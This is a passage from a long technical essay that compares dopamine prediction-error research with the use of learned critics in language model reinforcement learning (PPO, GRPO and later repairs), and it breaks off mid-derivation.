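On the first trial every estimate is 0, so the only error occurs when the juice arrives, and it is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. After learning, both states have a value of 1. The light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the juice then produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

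The neurons' response moved from the juice to the light, which a pure reward signal would not do. They fired only a short burst at the start of the wait, whereas a pure value signal would stay high throughout. They also responded to the juice again if it came half a second earlier or later than usual, so the prediction included the reward's timing as well as its size.

The dopamine neurons responded the same way to juice and to a morsel of apple. Schultz and colleagues noted that a learner with only such a general error signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, so other parts of the brain would have to track what the reward was.

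### Testing whether the signal causes learning

The recordings show only that dopamine firing resembles a prediction error. To test whether it also causes learning, researchers used an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and a light then starts to accompany the tone, the rat learns little about the light. In TD terms, the tone already predicts the full reward of 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value.

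Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, added the missing error artificially. They used optogenetics, genetically modifying rats so that laser pulses would make their dopamine neurons fire. While the rats learned about the tone and light together, the researchers stimulated these neurons for one second whenever the sugar arrived. When they later presented the light alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. The difference was clear on the first test but weaker when averaged over three tests.

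Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the stimulation made the sugar more attractive. They stimulated rats drinking one of two equally liked flavours, and this did not change which flavour the rats preferred. In another experiment, they replaced the sugar with water. Unstimulated rats soon lost interest in the port, while stimulated rats kept going to it. The next day, these rats still reached the port faster than the others, even without stimulation.

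### A circuit that computes the difference

For dopamine to be a TD error, the brain has to subtract each value estimate from the next. Campbell and colleagues looked for this computation in the connection between the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons. They first gave mice an odour followed, on 75 per cent of trials, by stimulation of dopamine fibres in place of a real reward. Over days of training, the dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, and their activity began to dip when the stimulation didn't come. Both effects were small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water.

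Meanwhile, D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens began to fire more after the odour and stayed more active throughout the wait. They did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity looked like a value signal rather than a reward signal.

The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light pulses, such as steady trains and ramps. Dopamine rose when the stimulation started and dropped when it stopped. During steady stimulation it settled slightly below its normal level, which also fits the TD rule. If the value stays at V and no reward arrives, the error is γV − V, which is negative when the discount factor γ is below 1. The researchers estimated from these responses that γ was 0.53 per second, so a reward five seconds away would count for about 4 per cent of its full value.

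They also tested the circuit with real rewards. They trained mice to expect water after an odour, then injected a drug that silences neurons into the nucleus accumbens. The dopamine response to the odour shrank, and the response to the expected water grew sharply, but the response to unexpected water did not change. The drug seems to have removed the prediction that the brain normally subtracts from the reward. This is strong evidence that the circuit can compute a TD error, but it doesn't show that animals use it this way in everything they learn.

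### Signals that do not fit

In 2013, researchers reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a fully predicted reward (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Such a reward should cause no prediction error during the approach, so some took the climb to mean that dopamine signals value or motivation instead.

The usual reply is that the estimated value rises more and more steeply near the goal. If it goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the errors without discounting are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which also form a ramp. This is plausible, but a learner should gradually remove errors it can predict, so there must be some reason the estimate keeps this shape.

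The ramps also depend on how much time passes between approaches to the reward. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, had mice run down a virtual hallway for sugar. The mice ran about equally fast whether the breaks between runs were long or short, but the ramps appeared only when the breaks were short. A theory based only on the distance to the reward would not predict this.

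Another difficulty is that dopamine neurons respond to new things that predict no reward. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new, neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice, and that this response faded away with repetition. A learner that initially expects reward from anything unfamiliar would show a similar pattern. However, when Campbell and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens, the response to new odours did not change, so that response probably doesn't come from the same learned prediction.

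The most serious challenge comes from learning in which value doesn't change. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, found that dopamine also drives learning about which neutral event follows another. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Suppressing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented animals from learning the connection, and the researchers concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal.

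These results also raise the question of whether a rat in the blocking experiment goes to the port because the light has become valuable or because the light makes it expect sugar. In three experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, and the cues became linked to the events that followed without gaining value of their own. But the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes monkeys that came to prefer a picture followed by juice plus stimulation over one followed by juice alone, which looks more like a change in value.

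Dopamine could help train both a model of what follows what and an estimate of how good those outcomes are. In that case, an animal's quick learning would not be evidence for a value function in particular, since a good model of the world also speeds up learning.

### Many predictions at once

Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, those that project to the nucleus accumbens behave most like prediction error signals, while others track variables such as movement. Several groups have therefore proposed that the brain keeps multiple value estimates, each with its own prediction error.

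*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere et al., 2025) reports evidence for this in mice learning a visual task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Some mice learned to use both positions. Others learned to use only one, for example by turning the wheel one way when they saw the pattern on the right and the other way when they didn't. The two strategies could be equally accurate.

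In mice with the one-sided strategy, dopamine in one part of the striatum responded only to the pattern on the side they used. After a correct choice on the other side, the response to the water stayed large, as if the mouse had predicted no reward. If dopamine reflected the full prediction, a mouse that was right 80 per cent of the time on both sides would expect a reward of 0.8 on both, and a correct choice on either side would produce an error of +0.2. The signal was instead an error relative to a partial prediction, based only on the patterns that the mouse had learned to use.

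Stimulation experiments supported this. When Liebana and colleagues triggered dopamine release after wrong choices, the mice became less accurate only on the side whose pattern they used to decide, whereas extra water after wrong choices affected their decisions more widely. The mice learned slowly, and the 30 out of 40 that succeeded took a median of 3,376 trials to reach 70 per cent accuracy. The researchers made the task difficult by presenting it in full from the first day, but the results still show that an error signal doesn't guarantee fast learning.

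Predictions can also differ in how optimistic they are. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons implement distributional reinforcement learning, in which a learner estimates the range of possible returns and not just their average. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. One estimate uses a step size α₊ for good surprises and α₋ for bad ones. It stops moving on average when

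α₊(10 − V) = α₋V, so V = 10α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

If α₊ is four times α₋, the estimate settles at 8, and if α₊ is a quarter of α₋, it settles at 2. A reward of 5 then gives an error of −3 for the optimistic estimate and +3 for the pessimistic one. Dabney and colleagues found such differences among dopamine neurons in mice. This spread would help a driver distinguish between two manoeuvres that are equally good on average when only one risks a crash. But Liebana and colleagues report that differences in optimism don't explain their results.

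Two 2025 papers in *Nature*, by Paul Masset and colleagues and by Margarida Sousa and colleagues, extended this idea to time. Campbell and colleagues cite estimates of the discount factor γ from the two studies of about 0.56 and 0.9 per second, and report that individual neurons keep the same discount factor across tasks. A range of discount factors lets the brain work out when a reward will come. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds both have a value of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 1.62, so using both discount factors distinguishes rewards that have the same value under one of them. Sousa and colleagues describe the result as a map of future reward.

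A mixture of this kind might also explain why animals and people discount steeply at first and then more slowly. With the two discount factors, a reward's average weight is 0.7 after one second and about 0.17 after ten, whereas a single γ of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.03 after ten seconds. Campbell and colleagues propose this explanation but have not tested it.

### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, rejects the idea that dopamine is a TD error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In a busy world, this takes less effort than predicting what will follow every sight and sound. The animal can then turn what it has learned into a forecast using Bayes' rule:

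p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If a tone came before nine out of ten rewards, and tones are twice as common as rewards, the predicted chance that a reward follows a tone is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In this theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the two theories predict different results. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should be largest at the start and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, a tone sometimes sounded while a mouse was still waiting for the reward from an earlier tone. In the standard TD model,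 the second tone signals that the reward has been delayed, so dopamine should dip, but the researchers saw a small positive response.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest TD model, but some of them depend on how the learner represents its situation. A TD learner that tracked the two tones separately would expect two rewards and have a positive error at the second tone. Qian and colleagues also found evidence against the retrospective theory. They added extra rewards to a task, which weakened an animal's response to the original cue more when the rewards came without warning than when a different cue signaled them. Under the retrospective theory, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the response, because neither follows the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the theory by proposing that animals treat the two cues as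 similar, so that a signaled reward partly supports the response to both.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a short tone meant sugar, and varied only the time between trials. They measured the speed of learning by counting how many trials it took before a mouse began to lick in anticipation.

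| Time between trials | Trials needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of up to ten minutes between trials, mice given ten times as many trials in the same period learned no faster. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. Learning speed depended on the time between rewards rather than between tones. When only half the tones led to sugar, mice needed about 45 rewards instead of 94. Mice with one-minute gaps but only six trials a day still learned slowly, so the number of trials per day doesn't explain the difference.

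The retrospective theory predicts this because the animal updates its association at each reward. If rewards are rarer, each update has to be larger to cover the same stretch of the past. A TD model can come close to the observed behaviour if its step size grows with the gap, but TD learning doesn't explain why it should. Burke and colleagues also found that the dip for a missing reward appeared only after about 107 unrewarded tones, whereas the response to the tone appeared after about 25. Under TD learning, the dip should come first, because the waiting state gains value before the light does in the example with the light and juice.

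This result shows that an animal's learning speed can depend on much more than how early it gets an error signal. It doesn't mean that a teenager could learn to drive from a few well-spaced lessons. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills need repetition for other reasons, such as having to tell similar sights or movements apart.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account of dopamine substantially or to abandon it. Given the evidence from Campbell and colleagues, researchers seem unlikely to abandon it completely, at least for the nucleus accumbens. A broader account, in which dopamine carries several kinds of prediction error, currently seems more promising than either the original theory or a purely retrospective one.

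### Values, errors and feelings

The brain probably has something like a learned value function. This conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the TD theory, since the retrospective theory also ends with a forecast of reward. But dopamine would be the wrong place for Sutskever to look for the value function itself. In the TD account, dopamine is the error that corrects the value, and the sustained firing of D1 neurons is closer to the value itself.

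Calling either signal an emotion would be a further step. A typical dopamine burst lasts only one or two tenths of a second, while unease about a car being too close to the kerb can last as long as the car stays there. Very few of the neurons that Schultz and colleagues describe responded to signs of something unpleasant, which makes them a poor candidate for fear, although other dopamine neurons may help animals learn about threats. The signal can also change without any obvious change in behaviour, as in two of Burke's mice, which developed a normal dopamine response to the tone but never learned to lick in anticipation. Prediction errors may well contribute to joy or disappointment, but these experiments measured firing, dopamine release and behaviour, which don't show what an animal felt.

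## Why language model training dropped the learned critic, and how critics fail

An animal's brain seems to compute prediction errors, which requires value estimates, but most developers of language models have stopped training a value function, or critic. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of the rest of reinforcement learning, where methods with a critic dominate because the policy gradient is so noisy without one. Developers had practical reasons for dropping the critic, and researchers who later measured critics' predictions found that they were often poor.

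### From PPO to GRPO

The developers who first trained language models on human feedback relied mainly on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. PPO samples a batch of responses, gives each token an advantage Â, and then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps that ratio within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage is 20 per cent more likely than before, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. This limits how much one lucky batch can change the model.

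The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO keeps the clipping but computes the advantage without a critic. DeepSeek then used it to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first version, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. At each training step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after this success.

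### The same credit for every token

With no discounting, the two methods compute the advantage like this:

PPO: Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

GRPO: Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The PPO formula is generalized advantage estimation, where t indexes tokens and the critic provides V. In the GRPO formula, i indexes attempts at the same question. The formula does not depend on t, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

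Suppose a model tries a problem four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Attempt | Score | GRPO advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| Second | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| Third | 0 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +1 |

Suppose that in the first attempt the model drops a minus sign, corrects the error and still gets the right answer. GRPO gives +1 to the error, the correction and everything in between. With an accurate critic and λ = 0, PPO would give the error −0.4, as in the earlier example, and the correction +0.3. GRPO can still train the model to avoid the error, because attempts that contain it fail more often, but this takes many attempts.

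GRPO still uses a value estimate. The group's mean score estimates the value of the prompt alone, through sampling rather than learning. When all the attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare results more weight. If only one attempt in four had succeeded, its tokens would get +1.73 and the others −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages in the table would be +0.5 and −0.5.

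### Memory, simplicity and unreliable estimates

Of the reasons for dropping the critic, memory use is the easiest to check. A critic for a language model is usually another language model of about the same size, and training it takes much more memory than running it. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed to train a critic with 7 billion parameters at 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, including what the optimiser stores.

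A critic also adds settings that developers have to get right. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. With one of these settings, λ, at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1, it came close. DeepSeek found that GRPO got slightly better results with less tuning and less memory, but this doesn't show that critics can't work.

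The third reason was that the critic's estimates were unreliable. *DeepSeekMath* had already observed that usually only the last token gets a score, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes this worse. A model that reflects and revises may contradict what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is harder to predict from a partial response.

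The value is still defined when a model can revise its work, but the critic has to account for how well that particular model catches its own mistakes. This ability changes during training.

*DeepSeek-R1* also gives a reason for choosing GRPO over PPO that has little to do with the critic. Developers often penalise a policy for drifting away from the original model. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty can grow with the length of the response and discourage long reasoning. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward.

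Yang and colleagues also note that language model developers had used critics only to reduce noise. In some other areas of reinforcement learning, the policy learns directly from the critic's estimates of different actions. That is hard with a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens, so language model developers gave up less by dropping the critic than roboticists would have.

### Checking critics against fresh continuations

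Credit assignment is supposed to matter most when rewards come late, so it was puzzling that GRPO, which gives every token the same credit, matched PPO, which tries to distinguish between them. In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed that this happened because PPO's critics hardly distinguished between steps either.

They tested the critics of two small models on mathematics problems, using the success rate of 256 fresh continuations as the true value of each step. The critic of the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, often rated hopeless positions as promising and promising ones as hopeless. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose only to about 65 per cent during training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the best one. For most of training, it did little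 better than the one in five expected by chance.

The critic's errors also grew as the solution went on. The researchers suspect it had memorised how solutions to the training problems tend to begin, which helped less later, where solutions differ more.

The problem did not show up in the usual training statistics. Developers judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. Here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well on this measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't rank two ways of continuing the same solution.

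The researchers then replaced the critic's estimates with the average result of nine fresh continuations from each step, leaving the rest of PPO unchanged, and called the method VinePPO. An average of nine pass-or-fail results is unbiased but rough, with a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. VinePPO reached a higher final accuracy than PPO and GRPO. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller, 1.1-billion-parameter model and in two thirds of the time for the larger one.

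Unlike many others, this comparison separates faster learning from better generalization. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO was more accurate on new problems. More accurate credit therefore seems to have helped the models generalize, at least to mathematics problems similar to those in training. However, the method takes a lot of compute for long responses, because the model has to write nine endings from every step.

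### Collapse on long responses

A worse failure appeared when developers used PPO to train models to reason at length. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that a model with 32 billion parameters got worse at AIME problems and gave much shorter responses soon after training began. They traced the failure to two mistakes in how developers set up the critic.

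The first was to start the critic as a copy of a reward model. Both read a text and produce a number, but a reward model learns to score only finished responses. It tends to give an unfinished response a low score, which rises as the text approaches completion. If a critic does this, every step seems to improve the expected outcome.

Suppose a model's chance of success is 0.5 at each of four steps, so no step should get any credit on average. The critic instead predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average TD error is then +0.1 at every step, including the last, where the average reward of 0.5 replaces a prediction of 0.4. With λ = 0.95, the average advantages are:

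| Step | Critic's prediction | True value | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.37 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.29 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.10 |

Training with these numbers reinforces whatever the model writes early on, regardless of its quality. Yuan and colleagues measured the same slope in their own runs and concluded that it made the responses shrink.

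The second mistake was to use λ = 0.95 for the critic's own training targets. At that setting, the final reward has almost no weight in the targets for tokens more than a hundred from the end. For tokens early in a long response, the critic therefore learned almost entirely from its own predictions at later tokens, which started out wrong.

Yuan and colleagues fixed both problems with a version of PPO called VC-PPO. They first kept the policy frozen and trained the critic on the real outcomes of the policy's responses. The critic's error fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly, as it learned which tokens were promising. They then trained the policy, using λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 on AIME, GRPO scored 35.8 and VC-PPO scored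 41.9. With twice that limit, GRPO scored 38.9 and VC-PPO scored 48.8.

They also varied λ for the policy alone. The model scored 41.9 with λ = 0.99 but only 29.4 with λ = 1. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's finding that PPO needed λ = 1. But ordinary PPO uses the same λ for the critic and the policy, so DeepSeek may have gained mostly from giving the critic better targets. Once those targets are good, the policy benefits from relying partly on the critic's predictions.

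The same ByteDance group went further in *VAPO* (2025). Its main addition was to make λ for the policy depend on the response's length, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Since the weights 1 + λ + λ² + … add up to about 1/(1 − λ), a token's advantage now depends mainly on changes in the critic's predictions over roughly the next 5 per cent of the response. With λ fixed at 0.95, it depends mainly on about the next 20 tokens, however long the response is. Even with the longer window, the final reward has almost no direct weight at the first token. It can affect the policy's update there only through the critic's predictions, so the critic has to be trained correctly.

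The researchers removed one part of the method at a time and measured the AIME 2024 score:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

On the same base model, DeepSeek had reported 47 with GRPO, and an improved critic-free method called DAPO had reached 50. VAPO reached DAPO's score in 60 per cent as many training steps. Four of VAPO's changes don't involve the critic, and removing any one of them lowered its score by 5 to 14 points. DAPO already used three of them, so of the four, only extra training on the model's own correct answers could explain part of VAPO's lead. Without that training, VAPO scored 54. The much larger drop from 60 to 11 is better evidence about critics, because it came from removing a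 single preparatory step.

### Predictions that stay level

These repairs stopped the collapse, but they didn't ensure that a critic could track how the value changes within a single response. Li, Yan and colleagues tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026). They took 64 responses to mathematics problems, cut each off at 19 different points, and had the model finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The value measured from these completions often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction barely moved and sometimes went the wrong way. This problem, which they call value flattening, appeared throughout training in both correct and incorrect responses.

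*TPPO* (2026) separately reports that critics didn't reliably predict even whether the model's chance of success would rise or fall, and that further training didn't reliably fix this. That chance fell by 0.992 in one example, when the model wrongly asserted that x = 0 was an equation's only solution, and rose by 0.430 after a correct step in a counting problem.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first starts from the critic's loss, the quantity that its training reduces. They used λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, so the target is R at every token. Write vₜ for the prediction at token t, v̄ for the average prediction over the response, and T for the number of tokens. Each error splits into two parts:

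vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

When we square this and average over the response, the cross term vanishes because the deviations from the average add up to zero. What remains is

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any rise or fall in the predictions adds to the loss.

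In the maths example, the true value is 0.6 at a point before the dropped sign and 0.2 at a point after it, for an average of 0.4. If the attempt fails, a critic that predicts these true values has a loss of (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20, while a critic that predicts 0.4 at both points has a loss of 0.16. If the attempt succeeds, the losses are 0.40 and 0.36. Correctly predicting the drop in value therefore raises the loss by 0.04 whether the attempt fails or succeeds.

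However, the penalty can only be part of the explanation, because over many attempts the true values still give the lowest possible loss. The state before the slip also occurs in attempts without it, so the critic can't lower its prediction there just to match the attempts that go wrong. In the example, the model drops the sign one time in five and otherwise writes a line from which it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Over all attempts, the correct predictions have an average loss of 0.22, only slightly below the 0.24 of a critic that predicts 0.6 everywhere. Most of the loss comes from luck that no critic can predict, so training on limited data only weakly pushes the critic to follow changes in the true value.

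The second explanation is that neighbouring tokens teach the critic nearly the same thing. In text, two neighbouring states differ by a single token. The critic turns each state into a list of numbers hₜ and multiplies it by a list of weights w to get its prediction. The gradient of the squared error with respect to these weights is

gₜ = 2(vₜ − R)hₜ

If two states have similar lists and both predictions are too low, their updates point in almost the same direction. If the lists have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, an update to w that raises one prediction by 0.1 raises the other by 0.099. Thousands of such updates from one response move its predictions up or down together. Li and colleagues found that the gradients of nearby tokens stayed very similar throughout training and were less similar for tokens farther apart.

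During training, the critic got better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. This fits the earlier finding that a critic could have high explained variance and still rank next steps at close to chance. With λ = 1, a critic that predicts the same value throughout a response gives every token the same advantage, as GRPO does, but requires training a second model.

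The researchers also found flattening outside language, in a simple game called FrozenLake. An agent crosses a grid of slippery ice and gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the goal without falling into a hole. The value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from there, so the researchers could compare every prediction with the correct value. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. But a larger grid also gives the agent more squares to learn about, so the test doesn't show how much of the smoothing comes from the loss and how much from too little experience.

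### Training the critic on three states per response

Li and colleagues address this problem by training the critic on far fewer states. Their method, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through each response, and also at 95 per cent in responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The policy still uses the critic's predictions at every token. The squared error in those predictions was lower than with ordinary PPO by 36 per cent at the first point, 11 per cent at the second and 21 per cent at the third.

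The models also learned more. The table gives their average accuracy (%) on seven mathematics tests and on six tests of other kinds of reasoning, which the training did not cover.

| Model and tests | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, other reasoning | 19.3 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
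| 8 billion parameters, other reasoning | 38.2 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain over PPO is between 7 and 8 points on both sets of tests for the smaller model, but only about 2 points for the larger one. The repair may therefore matter less for more capable models, although two sizes are too few to tell. The gains on other kinds of reasoning suggest that the improvement isn't limited to the kind of problem used in training.

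A further experiment makes the explanation less certain. With three to eight well-spaced states per response, the smaller model did better than with ordinary PPO, but with 16 or 64 the advantage mostly disappeared, which fits the idea of redundant updates. Three states chosen at random, however, gave an accuracy of 36.6 per cent, slightly below ordinary PPO. Three random points in a response of several thousand tokens are usually far apart, so they should avoid redundant updates almost as well as fixed points do, and the variance penalty applies to just as few predictions. Something else about the fixed positions must therefore also matter.

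Part of the reason may be that the end of the response is covered. Adding the point 95 per cent of the way through raised accuracy only from 44.1 to 45.6, but cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3 to 1.1 per cent.

### Other faults, and ways around them

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault other than flattening, which concerns responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. Developers often discard these from the training data for both the policy and the critic, so the policy learns to increase its success rate among finished responses only. Suppose 60 of 100 responses finish and 30 are right, a success rate of 50 per cent. If later only 40 finish and 24 are right, the rate rises to 60 per cent, although the model solves fewer problems. As a remedy, *EasyPPO* proposes leaving unfinished responses out of the policy's update but keeping them in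 the critic's data.

Zhou and colleagues also found that questions with very unpredictable outcomes can dominate the critic's updates. A question the model solves half the time produces large errors even when the critic is right, because every result is 0.5 away from the correct prediction. They therefore give such questions less weight.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, blame the form of the critic instead. An ordinary critic reads a partial response and produces a number in a single pass, without reasoning first. They trained critics of this kind with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and at every size the error varied sharply with the random starting conditions. They cite theoretical results suggesting that some value functions need more sequential computation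 than one pass allows. Their critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, was more accurate and improved more with size.

Both diagnoses could be right. Shan and colleagues trained their ordinary critics on every token, so flattening may partly explain why making them larger didn't help. SP³O reduced the error without changing the critic's form, but most of the error remained.

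The reasoning critic also needs information about the policy whose success it is predicting. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, along with an instruction to infer the policy's abilities from the policy's own output. Without enough of this information, even GPT-5, a far stronger model than the policy, predicted the values poorly.

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, try to recover separate credit for each token without a critic. They start from a training objective that rewards success but penalises drift from a frozen copy of the original model. For the policy that is best under this objective, the advantage of a token is

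Aₜ = β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) − β KL(sₜ)

Here π_ref is the frozen copy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(sₜ) is the average of the log ratio over all possible next tokens. A token that training has made unusually likely therefore counts as good. The formula is only approximately true for a policy that is still learning, but the method uses it during training and adjusts the policy so that the advantages in each attempt add up to that attempt's score minus the group's average. The method did better than GRPO on four mathematics tests, and was still ahead when the researchers reversed a quarter of the rewards.

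*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps the critic and combines several repairs to it. It restricts the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, trains the critic on actual outcomes and adjusts λ to the response's length. With one response per question, the resulting method matched or beat methods that need a group of responses, and the paper concludes that critics are not inherently a weakness in language model training. The evidence covers only mathematics and tasks graded against written criteria. The comparisons give each method the same number of attempts but don't count the extra computation and memory that the critic requires.

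## When a learned critic pays for itself in language model training

Most reports that a repaired critic matches or beats GRPO are based on a single batch size, which is the number of attempts used in each policy update. VAPO, for instance, used 512. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size widely and found that it strongly affects whether a critic is worth having.

### The same comparison at many batch sizes

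The experiments consisted of more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, in three settings. In the control tasks, a small network swung a pendulum upright or controlled a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, for 5, 25 or 200 actions. In maths, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote a single answer of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests then graded the machine's state.

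GRPO and PPO maximised the same objective in these runs, so differences in clipping can't explain the results. They differed only in how they computed the advantages and how many attempts they made at each task. GRPO made several and PPO made one, so a PPO batch covered more tasks.

The researchers also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic. They tied λ to the length of the attempt, as VAPO does, but tried three settings. In a long attempt, the final score's direct weight in the first action's advantage was almost zero, 14 per cent or 51 per cent, depending on the setting, and the critic's predictions supplied the rest.

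### Why the lead should change hands

Both methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward, and Wei and colleagues describe each estimate with two numbers. Its alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient (this has nothing to do with aligning AI with human goals). An alignment of 1 means that the estimates point the right way on average. The noise scale, ν (nu), is the variance of the estimate from one attempt, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. With B attempts per update, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is about

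c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces ν/B, so the cosine rises towards c but cannot exceed it. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic typically lowers both the noise scale and the alignment, which helps while noise is the main source of error but hurts after that.

Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000, and PPO has 0.8 and 500. With 100 attempts per update, the expected cosine is about 0.22 for GRPO and 0.33 for PPO. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.91 for GRPO and 0.78 for PPO. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO takes the lead:

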